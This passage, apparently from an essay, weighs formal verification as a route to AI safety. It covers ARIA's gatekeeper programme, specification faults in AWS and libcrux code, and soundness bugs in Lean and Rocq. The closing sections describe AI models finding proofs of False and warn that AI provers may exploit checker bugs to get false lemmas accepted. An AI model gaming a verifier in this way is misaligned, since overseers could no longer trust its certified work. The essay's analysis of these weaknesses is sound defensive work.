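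But nobody can use the known laws of particle physics to calculate how a new protein will affect a patient. Biologists find out by experiment, as engineers do for much simpler materials, and a fact that comes from experiments enters a proof as an assumption. Omohundro's reply also leaves out the initial data. The 2024 paper he co-wrote concedes in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that people can only learn from observation.

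Nora Ammann, another co-author of that paper, now directs the largest research programme in this field. She and her co-authors had already given three answers to the claim that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee weakens accordingly. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself need an accurate world model, so such models must be possible. Third, every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

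The first answer is sound, but a model that reflects the uncertainty in biology might produce a guarantee too weak to use. The second has a gap, because an attacker needs only one plan to work and can correct it along the way, while the defender's model has to be accurate for every plan the specification is meant to exclude. The attacker's model may also be a neural network that nobody can audit. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, finds that accurate predictions alone don't establish that a learned world model is safe, since errors in memory, planning or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions. One proposal for closing this gap, from *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), is for an agent to build a symbolic abstraction alongside its predictive model, with a measurable error between the two, so that a verifier can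 work on the abstraction.

The third answer is the best, but Zac Hatfield-Dodds disputes its value. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that about a million Python developers use. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that the three-part scheme only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time on threat modelling, which means listing the possible dangers and asking directly why each would or wouldn't occur. Dalrymple and colleagues would reply that regulators and outsiders can challenge a written model assumption by assumption, as they do in other safety-critical industries. Threat modelling and building a world model overlap a good deal, since a world model would have to start from a list of dangers.

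Hatfield-Dodds is harshest about DNA, where he says that a proof of safety for humans would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what all of human DNA does, and the purpose of some recently discovered RNA in the gut is still unclear. A conservative verifier could reject every sequence it cannot prove safe. That would protect people from new viruses, but it would also block most research on new medicines, so it would fail the second half of the specification. Hatfield-Dodds seems to be right about the general DNA proposal, and the fixed list is the only version that anyone could build soon.

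A commenter on Dickson's essay, otherwise a great supporter of proof-carrying code, pointed out that software causes a similar problem. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because the specification concerns only that program. Proving that the program won't harm anything else on the internet is much harder, because the specification would have to cover every server the program could reach. For example, a series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in some old database server.

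Omohundro responded by narrowing the goal to making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, so that, for instance, no adversary of a specified kind could extract a secret key. Each server's owner would prove the server secure, so nobody would have to prove that every visitor is harmless. This approach does not cover an AI that acts outside the protected systems, for example in a hidden factory of its own, an issue Omohundro called "potentially huge". His final design requires all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the greatest danger in the years before it exists.

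### Can verified tools replace work on AI safety?

Hatfield-Dodds supports the use of AI to write verified software, but he denies that this can replace work on the safety of general AI. His first reason is competition. Hand-written or generated code won't outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so companies will go on using neural networks for them, and somebody has to deal with the remaining risks. (He also thinks that the weights of these networks are far too large for verification tools.)

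Tegmark and Omohundro reply that neural networks have no advantage once training is over. This is still a prediction. It depends on mechanistic interpretability making it possible to turn a large language model into readable code that performs as well, which nobody has done.

His second reason is that a tool easily becomes an agent. If a company sells an AI that only answers questions, a customer can ask it which action a robot should take next, send the answer to the robot and repeat this in a loop. Omohundro would reply that the actions should be checked. An untrusted AI may propose any design or action with a proof that the proposal meets certain goals, and trusted equipment carries it out only if the proof is valid. The loop then does no harm as long as the robot has such a check and the specification rules out every harmful action, but neither condition holds for a customer who builds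 his own robot.

In *Safeguarded AI*, her programme's plan of May 2026, Ammann claims less than the early papers did. She assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up formal verification without anyone trusting them blindly, but says the gain still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. On this view, proof complements other safety work. For models of epidemics or the climate, she suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency rather than correctness. Smith wanted to give verification a similar name in 1985.

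### ARIA changes course

The programme, Safeguarded AI, belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK government funds. David Dalrymple designed the £59 million programme and published its first plan in early 2024. Under the plan, specialised AI systems would control things like energy grids, and a "gatekeeper" would allow their decisions only with a mathematical guarantee of safety. He hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should always work behind such gatekeepers. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams that began work on guarantees for safety-critical uses.

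In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explains why he stopped the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire most of the abilities he had planned to pay a specialist team to develop, and that he would probably not have selected any team. ARIA moved the £18 million to developing verification tools.

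It later also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, the original plan was based on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which proved wrong. Ammann, who took over as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

Neither of them reports that world models turned out to be impossible, so the change of course doesn't confirm Dickson's objection, but it does mean fewer experiments will test it. The first-round projects on physical systems are running to their scheduled end. In one of them, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

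The programme, which ends in late 2027, now has two parts. The first is an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann wants it to support certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. A classic example is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system runs and is lowest when the system is in its intended state. If a heater halves the temperature error every minute, the size of the error is such a function. Turing used a similar method to prove that his factorial routine stops. AI would search for the function, and a small trusted program would check that it keeps falling.

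The second part applies proof to cybersecurity. By late 2026 ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which presents ARIA's case for this work, says teams will work in eight-week sprints so they can keep adjusting their ambitions. It asks whether AI-enabled proof is ready for an effort on the scale of the Y2K software repairs.

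Most of this work concerns ordinary software and hardware. Even a project on containing AI agents would mainly prove properties of the container. Such a proof can establish which files and networks an agent can reach, but not what it will do with that access. The toolkit's theory also extends to systems that contain neural networks, such as a neural controller for a power grid. Ammann writes that traditional proofs about such a controller may not be feasible and hopes that certificates will work instead.

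### Verified cryptography at the Beneficial AI Foundation

The Beneficial AI Foundation, whose work Tegmark has presented at a workshop, has also begun with ordinary software. It is verifying curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography. The foundation's *Formally Verifying* lists the messaging service Signal and the anonymity network Tor among the library's users.

The library calculates with whole numbers modulo 2^255 − 19. These numbers don't fit in one 64-bit word, so on 64-bit machines the code stores each one as five pieces representing 51 bits apiece. A short specification can cover multiplication. If the pieces of the two inputs represent a and b, the pieces of the result must represent a × b modulo 2^255 − 19. Testing is a poor check because a mistake in carrying from one piece to the next may give wrong results for only a tiny fraction of inputs.

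The Foundation has two projects on the library, one of which uses Verus. The other, described in Beneficial AI Foundation's *Curve25519-dalek*, uses the tool Aeneas to translate the code into Lean. It covers a chosen subset of the library's functions and is also meant to show how others could verify large programs faster and more cheaply. As at Tezos, the result depends on a faithful translation.

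Slides by Tegmark describe a companion tool, VeriLib, that links each Rust function to its Lean proof and lists every axiom and every step left unproved, and why. Such a list would have helped VIPER's customers. In April 2026 the Foundation and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, announced a larger challenge called Signal Shot. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that the challenge invites the community to verify Signal.

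The cryptographic library contains no AI, and its proofs don't depend on AGI being possible. They still fit the 2023 plan, because Tegmark and Omohundro proposed starting with well-specified problems, such as secure logins and encrypted messages, and leaving requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" for later.

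## Does the specification say what was wanted?

A specification of multiplication modulo 2^255 − 19 takes one line, and anyone who knows the arithmetic can check it. Most specifications, including one for sorting, are harder to get right, and a proof can succeed even when the specification is wrong.

If we require only ascending order, a routine can pass by always returning an empty list. If we also require the output to be as long as the input, the routine may answer [3, 1, 2] with [0, 0, 0]. Requiring every output item to occur in the input rules that out but allows [1, 1, 1]. We can add that every input item must occur in the output, yet the routine may still turn [1, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 2]. The specification has to require that the output is a rearrangement of the input:

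count(v, output) = count(v, input) for every value v

For a list of numbers, this clause and ascending order together fully determine the output. The smallest number must come first, the smallest of the rest next, and so on.

But people care about more than the output. A routine that tries every order of the items until it finds an ascending one also meets the specification. With 20 items it may need 2.4 × 10^18 attempts, which would take 77 years at a billion per second. The specification also doesn't limit memory use or rule out copying the list into a public log.

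The running time can also reveal secrets. Insertion sort makes 999 comparisons on 1,000 items that are already in order and 499,500 if they are in reverse order, so anyone who can time the program learns something about the list. A precondition and a postcondition describe a single run, but a rule against this leak has to compare two runs and require that they take equally long whenever their inputs differ only in the secret parts.

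Some requirements are hard to specify. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses leftpad, a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. Several people have proved versions of it correct. Their proofs concern the text's length as the programming language counts it, but users want columns that line up on the screen. A Hebrew letter with vowel and accent marks looks like one character but counts as several, so the program adds too little padding. A proof about what appears on screen would have to deal with Unicode, whose core specification has 1,243 pages, and with fonts in which five M's are wider than five vertical bars.

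### Amazon's proved C library

The best study of mistakes in working specifications concerns aws-c-common, a C library that other Amazon Web Services (AWS) libraries build on. AWS had written 169 "unit proofs" for it. A unit proof looks like a unit test, except that the data structure it sets up has arbitrary contents. It assumes the precondition, calls one function and asserts the postcondition. A tool called CBMC unrolls the loops up to a fixed limit and uses a solver to search for a run that satisfies the assumptions but breaks an assertion. If there is none, the function passes for all data that stays within that limit.

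AWS wrote these specifications in C, so other tools can read them too. *Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a year spent moving all 169 to SeaHorn, a similar tool; 153 to KLEE, which explores a program's paths one by one; and 146 to a tool that tries random inputs. Each tool makes different assumptions about memory, so a mistake missed with one may show up with another.

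The paper reports finding no new bugs in the library but several in the specifications. Its appendix describes seven faults. Six are errors in the specifications: two postconditions, a precondition, a data structure invariant, a comparison routine that many proofs shared, and a stand-in for a real function. The seventh is in the library's own code, which doesn't fit well with the report of no new bugs, though the paper doesn't establish whether it ever causes trouble in practice.

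These cases and one other from the study illustrate four ways in which a specification can fail.

A specification may leave out a property. One function in the library returns the first item of a linked list. AWS's proof checked only that the returned item was valid and that the list was still well formed, so a function that also deleted or altered an item would have passed. Priya and colleagues wrote a new version of the proof that requires the list to stay unchanged.

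A property may also be wrong. One function multiplies two 64-bit numbers and returns an error if the product is too large. In the error case, the postcondition should have checked that the product overflowed, but it checked whether the sum would. If both numbers are 2^33, their product is 2^66, which is too large, but their sum is only 2^34, so the correct function breaks the postcondition. CBMC never reported this because full verification took too long and AWS had limited the first number to 0 and 2^64 − 1, for which the wrong formula happens to work. SeaHorn could handle all values, and it found a counterexample as soon as Priya and colleagues removed the limit.

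AWS then corrected the formula, but the correction arguably created another fault. When CBMC analyses the library, it replaces the multiplication function with its own overflow check. The corrected postcondition uses the same check, so the proof compares that check with itself and covers none of the code that customers run.

A property can be true only because its conditions are never met. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so a tool can prove anything about a function whose precondition is impossible. If the midpoint function required both L < H and H < L, a tool could prove that it always returns 42. AWS's proof for a function that swaps two entries in a queue had this fault. In simplified form, it made a check only if a < b − 5 *and* a ≥ b + 5. The author had meant "or", but as written no values satisfy both conditions, so the check never ran and could not fail.

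Finally, there may be code that no property covers. The function aws_is_mem_zeroed tests whether a block of memory contains only zeros. It reads the memory in a way that the C standard forbids for most data, so a compiler may move the read ahead of the writes that zero the memory, and the function then returns the wrong answer. CBMC did not analyze this function either, because AWS gave the tool a substitute for it.

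CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq, has had similar problems. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, one bug in a proved analysis went undetected because the specification required too little, and another because of a false axiom.

### How vacuity detection works

SeaHorn's vacuity detection exposed a fault that had been in the swap proof for at least two years. For every assertion, the tool checks whether any run that satisfies the assumptions can reach it. A user can do the same check by hand by replacing the assertion with "false". If the proof still succeeds, no such run reaches the assertion, so proving the original gave no information about the code.

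Vacuity detection also led indirectly to the most important of the seven faults. Each of the library's byte buffers records a capacity (the amount of memory it owns) and a length (the amount in use). AWS's invariant allowed a buffer with a capacity of 10 and a length of 0 to own no memory. In SeaHorn's original model of memory allocation, requests for memory always succeeded, and the tool warned that some assertions were unreachable. Priya and colleagues changed the model so that requests could fail. One of the proofs then failed, which led them to the invariant. In response, AWS reviewed all its CBMC proofs and fixed numerous other problems.

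Vacuity detection gives false warnings when a compiler copies a piece of code and only one copy is unreachable. Compilers also delete code that can never run, which may include the assertion that should trigger a warning. SeaHorn can report these deletions, but most are unrelated to specifications, so the reports are too noisy to be useful. Vacuity detection also finds only unreachable assertions, so it would miss the errors in the multiplication formula and the linked-list assertions, which were all reachable.

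Priya and colleagues found six specification faults in 169 proofs, but they acknowledge that they don't know how many remain.

### The dispute over libcrux

In 2026, a public argument broke out over how much of a "formally verified" library had been verified. The company Cryspen publishes libcrux, a library of cryptographic routines in Rust, and hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to the holder of a public key. Libcrux includes ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, both of which should withstand quantum computers. Cryspen uses a tool called hax to translate the Rust code into F* for proof.

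The critic is Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, a company that audits cryptographic software. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) starts with an incident from November 2025, when Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys from the same seed on different machines. It adds five faults that Symbolic Software found itself and accuses Cryspen of using "formally verified" as a marketing term. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, brings the total to thirteen. Nine were in code that nobody had proved:

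| Fault in unproved code | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A substitute for a missing ARM instruction passes wrong arguments | Wrong keys and signatures on some machines |
| Versions for different processors disagree on byte order | Decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum protocol |
| hpke-rs doesn't check for an all-zero shared secret | An attacker can make the encryption keys predictable |
| The message counter in hpke-rs wraps around after 4.3 billion messages | The program reuses one-time values, which can expose messages |
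| ECDSA signatures have two valid forms | Trouble for systems that need a unique signature, such as Bitcoin |
| Ed25519 key generation alters the random seed too early | The seed loses 5 of its 256 random bits |
| A wrapper turns a decryption error into a crash | One malformed message stops the program |
| The ML-DSA verifier uses a limit twice as large as intended | It accepts some signatures that the standard rejects |
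| ML-DSA decoding checks the previous count instead of the current one | It accepts some signatures that the standard rejects |

Public security advisories collected in GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* confirm the ARM fault and both ML-DSA faults. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) gives the numbers for the doubled limit. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, the verifier must reject a signature if any number in it reaches 130,994. The code uses 262,066 instead, but the signature format can't hold a number above 131,072, so the check can never reject anything. The counter in hpke-rs had a similar fault, because the code compared a 32-bit number with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach.

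Symbolic Software argues that formal verification isn't designed to catch bugs like the first ones here. That seems wrong for the counter, because GNATprove requires a proof that adding 1 to an ordinary integer cannot overflow. That proof would have failed here, but nobody had tried to prove this part of the code.

### Wrong specifications beside correct code

The other four faults were in the specifications and proofs. Two of them were in the ML-KEM specification. ML-KEM shortens numbers between 0 and 3328 to d bits and later expands them again. To expand y, a program multiplies it by 3329/2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Whole-number division drops the remainder, so the program first adds half the divisor:

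- The standard requires (3329y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down.
- Cryspen's specification had (3329y + 1664) / 2^d, rounded down.

The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down, and belongs in the formula for shortening. For d = 1 and y = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) also reports that the encryption specification left out a conversion between two ways of representing a polynomial, and so added values in different representations. The Rust code was right in both places. For the missing conversion, the English comment above the code was also right, but the formal postcondition repeated the specification's mistake.

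The third fault was a lemma that gave the possible results of a function for reading 12-bit numbers as 0 or 1, when the true range is 0 to 4095. Someone had probably copied the lemma from the function for 1-bit numbers.

These three faults differ from AWS's wrong specifications because AWS's tool had checked its proofs. Cryspen's build settings made F* accept the relevant modules without checking them, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that ever changed this. Because the Rust code was correct, F* would have rejected a lemma stating that it met the wrong specification, so running the proofs should have exposed all three faults.

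That isn't true of the fourth fault. The ML-DSA proofs use a description of processor instructions in which a function that should multiply x by y was defined as x times x. F* hid this definition from its solver and gave the solver a list of unproved statements about the function instead. Symbolic Software concludes that every proof built on these statements is worthless. This seems too strong, since the statements describe ordinary multiplication, and the processor does multiply x by y. But if a proof step revealed the definition to the solver, the definition would contradict the statements, and anything can be proved from a contradiction.

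### Cryspen's answer

A week after the first report, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He wrote that bugs in such projects have repeatedly turned up in unproved parts, such as wrappers and platform-specific code, while large proved parts stayed free of them. He took the blame for the ARM fault. He described libcrux as a young library that was only partly verified and said Cryspen was making its documentation more precise. He also acknowledged that Cryspen doesn't prove that the compiled program is free of timing leaks, and added that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code."

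Symbolic Software published its findings on the specifications in response to that sentence. It also complains that Bhargavan didn't mention hpke-rs, which had two of the most serious faults, and that Cryspen blocked its GitHub account and then adopted its fixes. On the day of Bhargavan's reply, Cryspen (2026) published an advisory crediting Kobeissi with first reporting two of the faults, and it credited him again when it merged the ML-DSA fixes in March. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post firmly on Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan as telling *The Register* that "we did not do great with these advisories."

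Both sides have a commercial interest, and they use "verified code" in different senses. Bhargavan means the code that runs, and none of the four specification faults makes that code compute a wrong result. A later fault might count against him. RustSec (2026) recorded in May that one version of the ML-DSA verifier could accept a forged signature under a maliciously generated key, but it is unclear from the advisory whether the function responsible had been verified.

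Symbolic Software has the better argument about what users could have known. Cryspen's status table listed the module with the false lemma as verified for correctness, but a comment at the top of the file gave a weaker status, and the build settings skipped the proof. A customer who relied on the table would have believed that a machine had checked a proof, when the false lemma could not have passed such a check.

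Kobeissi also compares libcrux with AWS's verified cryptographic library and finds the same types of failure in both. The projects differ in how well they document what is proved, whether they rerun the proofs automatically, and how clearly they tell users. (In June 2026, Cryspen spun off its cryptographic engineering as a company called CE Labs, which is why the later versions of Kobeissi's texts use that name.)

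### Checking a specification

The most obvious defence is to have experts read the specification, which works best when it is short. They can concentrate on the top-level contract because a tool checks the internal contracts against the code and against each other. If the top-level contract is right and the tool is sound, a mistake in an internal contract can make the proof fail but can't make a false result pass. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that relies on this division of labour and writes the internal contracts itself.

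However, people can read a specification and still miss its mistakes. Bhargavan is an expert in verified cryptography, and according to Symbolic Software he wrote the faulty ML-KEM specification. Its two mistakes remained for 18 months. AWS recommended code review as well as coverage reports, which list the lines that a proof exercises. The report for the swap proof showed that the check never ran, but everyone seems to have missed this. Coverage reports are hard to act on because there are sometimes good reasons for a line never to run.

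Executable specifications can also be tested. SPARK contracts are executable, and Ortac makes many Gospel contracts executable too. One test of the expansion formula with d = 1 and y = 0 would have revealed the wrong constant. But tests on correct data can't reveal that a specification is too weak. AWS used its faulty buffer invariant in ordinary unit tests for years, and it always passed, because every correct buffer satisfies it. Testers also need to check whether the specification rejects wrong outputs. For sorting, they might try [] and [1, 2, 2] as outputs for the input [1, 1, 2]. This finds only the gaps that somebody thinks to test for, and some specifications can't be executed, such as those that refer to infinitely many values.

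A third defence is to prove that the specification implies simpler facts that everyone expects. For sorting, one could prove that exactly one output satisfies the specification, which rules out any missing property of the output. For ML-KEM, one might prove that expanding 0 gives 0. This fails for Cryspen's formula when d is 1, 4, 5 or 10, but succeeds for d = 11, the only other value ML-KEM uses here, because 1664/2048 rounds down to 0. (Symbolic Software writes that the formula is wrong on every input for all five values. For d = 11 it is wrong on 640 of the 2,048 inputs. The first is y = 2, where it gives 4 instead of 3.)

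An even more natural fact to prove is that expanding a number y and then shortening the result gives back y. Shortening v means calculating (2^d × v + 1664) / 3329, rounded down. If v comes from the faulty formula, 2^d × v + 1664 lies between 3329y + 3329 − 2^d and 3329y + 3328. Since 2^d is at most 2048, dividing by 3329 and rounding down always gives y. So the faulty specification passes this check for every input and every d, and a team that had proved only this fact would have become more confident in a wrong formula.

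### What would show that specifications can be made reliable

A useful experiment would have two teams write specifications separately from the same published standard, then try to prove them equivalent. Each place where the proof fails marks a mistake by one team or an ambiguity in the standard. If both teams made the same mistake, it would go unnoticed, so people outside both teams should also plant faults to measure how many the usual checks find. AWS's history suggests planting all four kinds of fault, since a method that reliably finds empty properties may miss wrong ones.

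Long-term records from widely used libraries would help too. Bhargavan gives one for HACL*, an older cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. In nine years, its developers twice found bugs in the high-level specifications behind 245,000 lines of verified F* code. That is encouraging, though Bhargavan helped write the library and the record counts only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Cryptographic specifications are also easier to check than most because they can be compared with official standards and test data. A similar record for software whose requirements start as a customer's wishes, such as a payroll system, would be much stronger evidence.

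## Can the proof checker, compiler and runtime be trusted?

A proof shows that a program's source code meets its specification, but the machine runs a binary. A proof checker checks the proof, a compiler translates the source code, and an assembler and a linker turn the result into the binary. The binary also relies on a runtime, a library for jobs such as allocating memory. A fault in the checker can let an incorrect program pass, and a fault in the compiler, assembler, linker or runtime can make a correct program behave incorrectly when it runs.

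### Why a small kernel helps

Rocq and Lean users seldom write out every step of a proof. They call tactics, which are small programs that search for the steps and may themselves call an SMT solver or any other tool. Monniaux and Boulmé explain that none of this adds to Rocq's trusted computing base, because the kernel checks the resulting proof. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. GNATprove has no such kernel to check the solvers' results, so a SPARK team has to trust each solver as a whole.

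The worst fault a kernel can have is to accept a proof of False, a statement that is false by definition, because every other statement follows from it. Accepting a proof of any simple falsehood, such as 0 = 1, is just as bad. Multiplying both sides by 2^31 gives 0 = 2^31. The midpoint function (L + H) / 2 is faulty because it overflows when L + H reaches 2^31, but if 2^31 equals 0, the sum is in range and the function passes the overflow check.

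In Rocq and Lean, a statement is a type and its proof is a program of that type, so the kernel has to be a stricter type checker than OCaml's. OCaml accepts the function `let rec f x = f x`, which never terminates when called, and gives it the type `'a -> 'b`, from anything to anything. In logic, this type means that any statement implies any other. Rocq's kernel therefore accepts a recursive function only if it can verify that the function terminates. Monniaux and Boulmé show that a user who turns off this check can prove False in a few lines.

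Bugs in such checks have turned up regularly. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate of one critical bug a year in Rocq. Some were in the fast evaluators that Rocq's developers added because the kernel is slow at long calculations. One evaluator mishandled types with more than 255 constructors (ways of building a value), which made it possible to prove False.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

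In March 2026, Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, look for proofs of False. Claude found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The result doesn't rank the two systems, because Claude received unequal hints for them. Claude also missed a bug of this kind in Lean's kernel. The bug became known in July, and the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that it was in every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0.

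That bug became known through a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published the supposed disproof, written in Lean with help from AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, and it used no extra axioms. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it as issue 14576.

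skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' own account. The bug concerned types whose definitions mention themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of trees. For these, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If the surrounding type had a parameter that it never used, the parameter vanished from the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it. An expression that made no sense could therefore sit in that place unnoticed.

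Ordinary source text can't trigger the bug, because Lean's front end checks the parameter before it reaches the kernel. Kumar's proof used a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean while Lean processes a file, to pass the definition directly to the kernel. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. They call the fault an implementation bug and say Lean's logic does not have this flaw.

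Paulson, whose proof assistant Isabelle competes with Lean, writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and that a monstrous new one might appear tomorrow.

### What the independent checkers caught

Lean can export a proof to a file, which other kernels can then check. The main independent kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the parameter that the official kernel skipped, but a week-old copy still accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. When an expression took a field out of a record, nanoda didn't check that the expression named the right type of record. Kumar's proof made this mistake, so it exploited a different bug in each kernel.

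Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suspects that models had become strong enough to find such bugs. Up-to-date versions of nanoda have neither bug.

Another checker, lean4lean, would not have caught the mistake, because its code for these definitions is a translation of the official kernel's and had the same mistake. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean isn't really an independent implementation.

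For proofs that may be dishonest, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which stops some attacks by checking the exported proof outside the process where the author's metaprograms ran. It protected its users from a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found earlier in July with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026). It did not protect them from bug 14576, because that flaw survives the export, according to the notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026).

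The developers then searched the kernel for more. The release notes for version 4.33.0 (10 August) list twelve changes under the heading of kernel soundness (Lean, 2026). Five fix soundness bugs, two of which also affected comparator users who didn't also run an external checker.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* documents a hole that remained in version 4.33.0. A kernel constantly has to check whether two expressions are equal by calculation. Lean's answers aren't always transitive, so it may find A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal, so A and C would count as equal if they were in the same group. But it checked the groups only if A and C had the same hash, a number calculated from an expression as a kind of fingerprint.

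The kernel's answer could thus depend on whether two fingerprints happened to match. The test pads its expressions so that their fingerprints match at one stage of the kernel's work but not at another. The kernel then gives different answers to the same question, leaves the induction hypothesis out of a rule for recursion, and accepts a proof of False. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* uses the same defect to prove False in a different way. Nanoda and lean4lean reject both tests, as does the official kernel since its developers replaced the cache.

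The arena is a public site where anyone can submit a kernel and run it against tests like these. In February, Breitner (2026) counted five checkers there, three of them serious and complete. By late August there were more than a dozen. Having many is useful because, according to a slide presentation by Lean (2026), a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that neither would reveal alone.

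Checking a proof with two independent checkers works well against accidental errors, since both will rarely accept the same faulty proof. But someone deliberately looking for a faulty proof that both accept needs only one bug in each checker and a way to exploit both bugs in the same proof, as Kumar's disproof did.

### When the compiler becomes part of the proof

Some proofs contain a calculation that a kernel may take far too long to perform one step at a time. Lean's native evaluation instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and accepts the result as a fact. Anyone who believes the theorem then has to trust the compiler and the runtime as well as the kernel.

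*soundness bug* (Carneiro, 2023) shows how easily native evaluation can let Lean prove a contradiction. Carneiro defined a value that is true if a random byte is at least 128 and false otherwise. In logic, a value without inputs can't change. He had Lean evaluate it natively twice, once to prove it false and once to prove it true. Each proof succeeds half the time, so one attempt in four yields both, which is a contradiction. Lean listed no axioms for the result, so readers had no warning that it relied on native evaluation.

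In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated a contradiction that does not depend on luck. The company's staff were testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6 when they found a bug in a function that extracts part of a string. In Lean's logic, the function correctly returns an empty string when asked for one byte at an extremely large position, but the compiled version returned the whole original string.

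The example used the string "a truly marvelous proof", a phrase from Fermat's note in a margin. The kernel could prove that a piece of the string was empty, while native evaluation "proved" that the same piece was the full text. This made an empty string equal to a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from that contradiction in a few lines. Stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 were affected. The developers fixed the memory-safety part of the fault within about three hours and the mismatch between the kernel and native evaluation after five days.

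A careful reader could have spotted the trick, which didn't exploit a kernel bug. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and it now records each native calculation as a separate axiom. The list for the Fermat "proof" had three standard entries and a fourth whose name showed that it came from native evaluation. Readers can check this list and reject proofs with entries from native evaluation, or openly accept the compiler as part of the evidence.

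A clean list of axioms isn't enough either. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line file in which Lean accepts the theorem 1 + 0 = 0. The first line redefines the plus sign to mean multiplication, so the theorem is true. The file passes Lean's build and checker, its list of axioms is clean, and Lean's commands for displaying a theorem show 1 + 0 = 0. All of these tools work correctly, but a person still has to check what the symbols in the final statement mean, as with any other specification.

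### Bugs that nobody meets by accident

Rocq's official list of critical bugs notes whether a user could trigger each one by accident. Monniaux and Boulmé found this reassuring in 2022. They argued that for such a bug to harm CompCert, someone would have to exploit it unknowingly in code that looks innocent to readers, and the faulty optimisation would have to fail so rarely that tests miss it. They considered this highly unlikely. For proofs written by people they were surely right, since nobody would accidentally pad an expression until its fingerprint matched another's.

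A kernel bug is more likely to let a false proof through when a program searches for any proof that the checker accepts. Suppose one attempt in ten million hit such a bug by chance. A person who makes a few thousand attempts in a career would almost certainly never see it. A prover allowed 100 million attempts at one false lemma would almost certainly hit it, on average after about ten million, and would stop there with the lemma accepted. A model that can read the kernel's source code could look for the bug directly instead of relying on chance.

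False lemmas are the worst case, because a checker can accept a proof of one only if the proof exploits a bug in the checker. True statements that are hard to prove are also at risk, since an exploit may be easier to find than a valid proof. Brossard reports that after the Collatz case, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, commented that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". Readers are unlikely to notice an exploit in a very long proof, and Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean.

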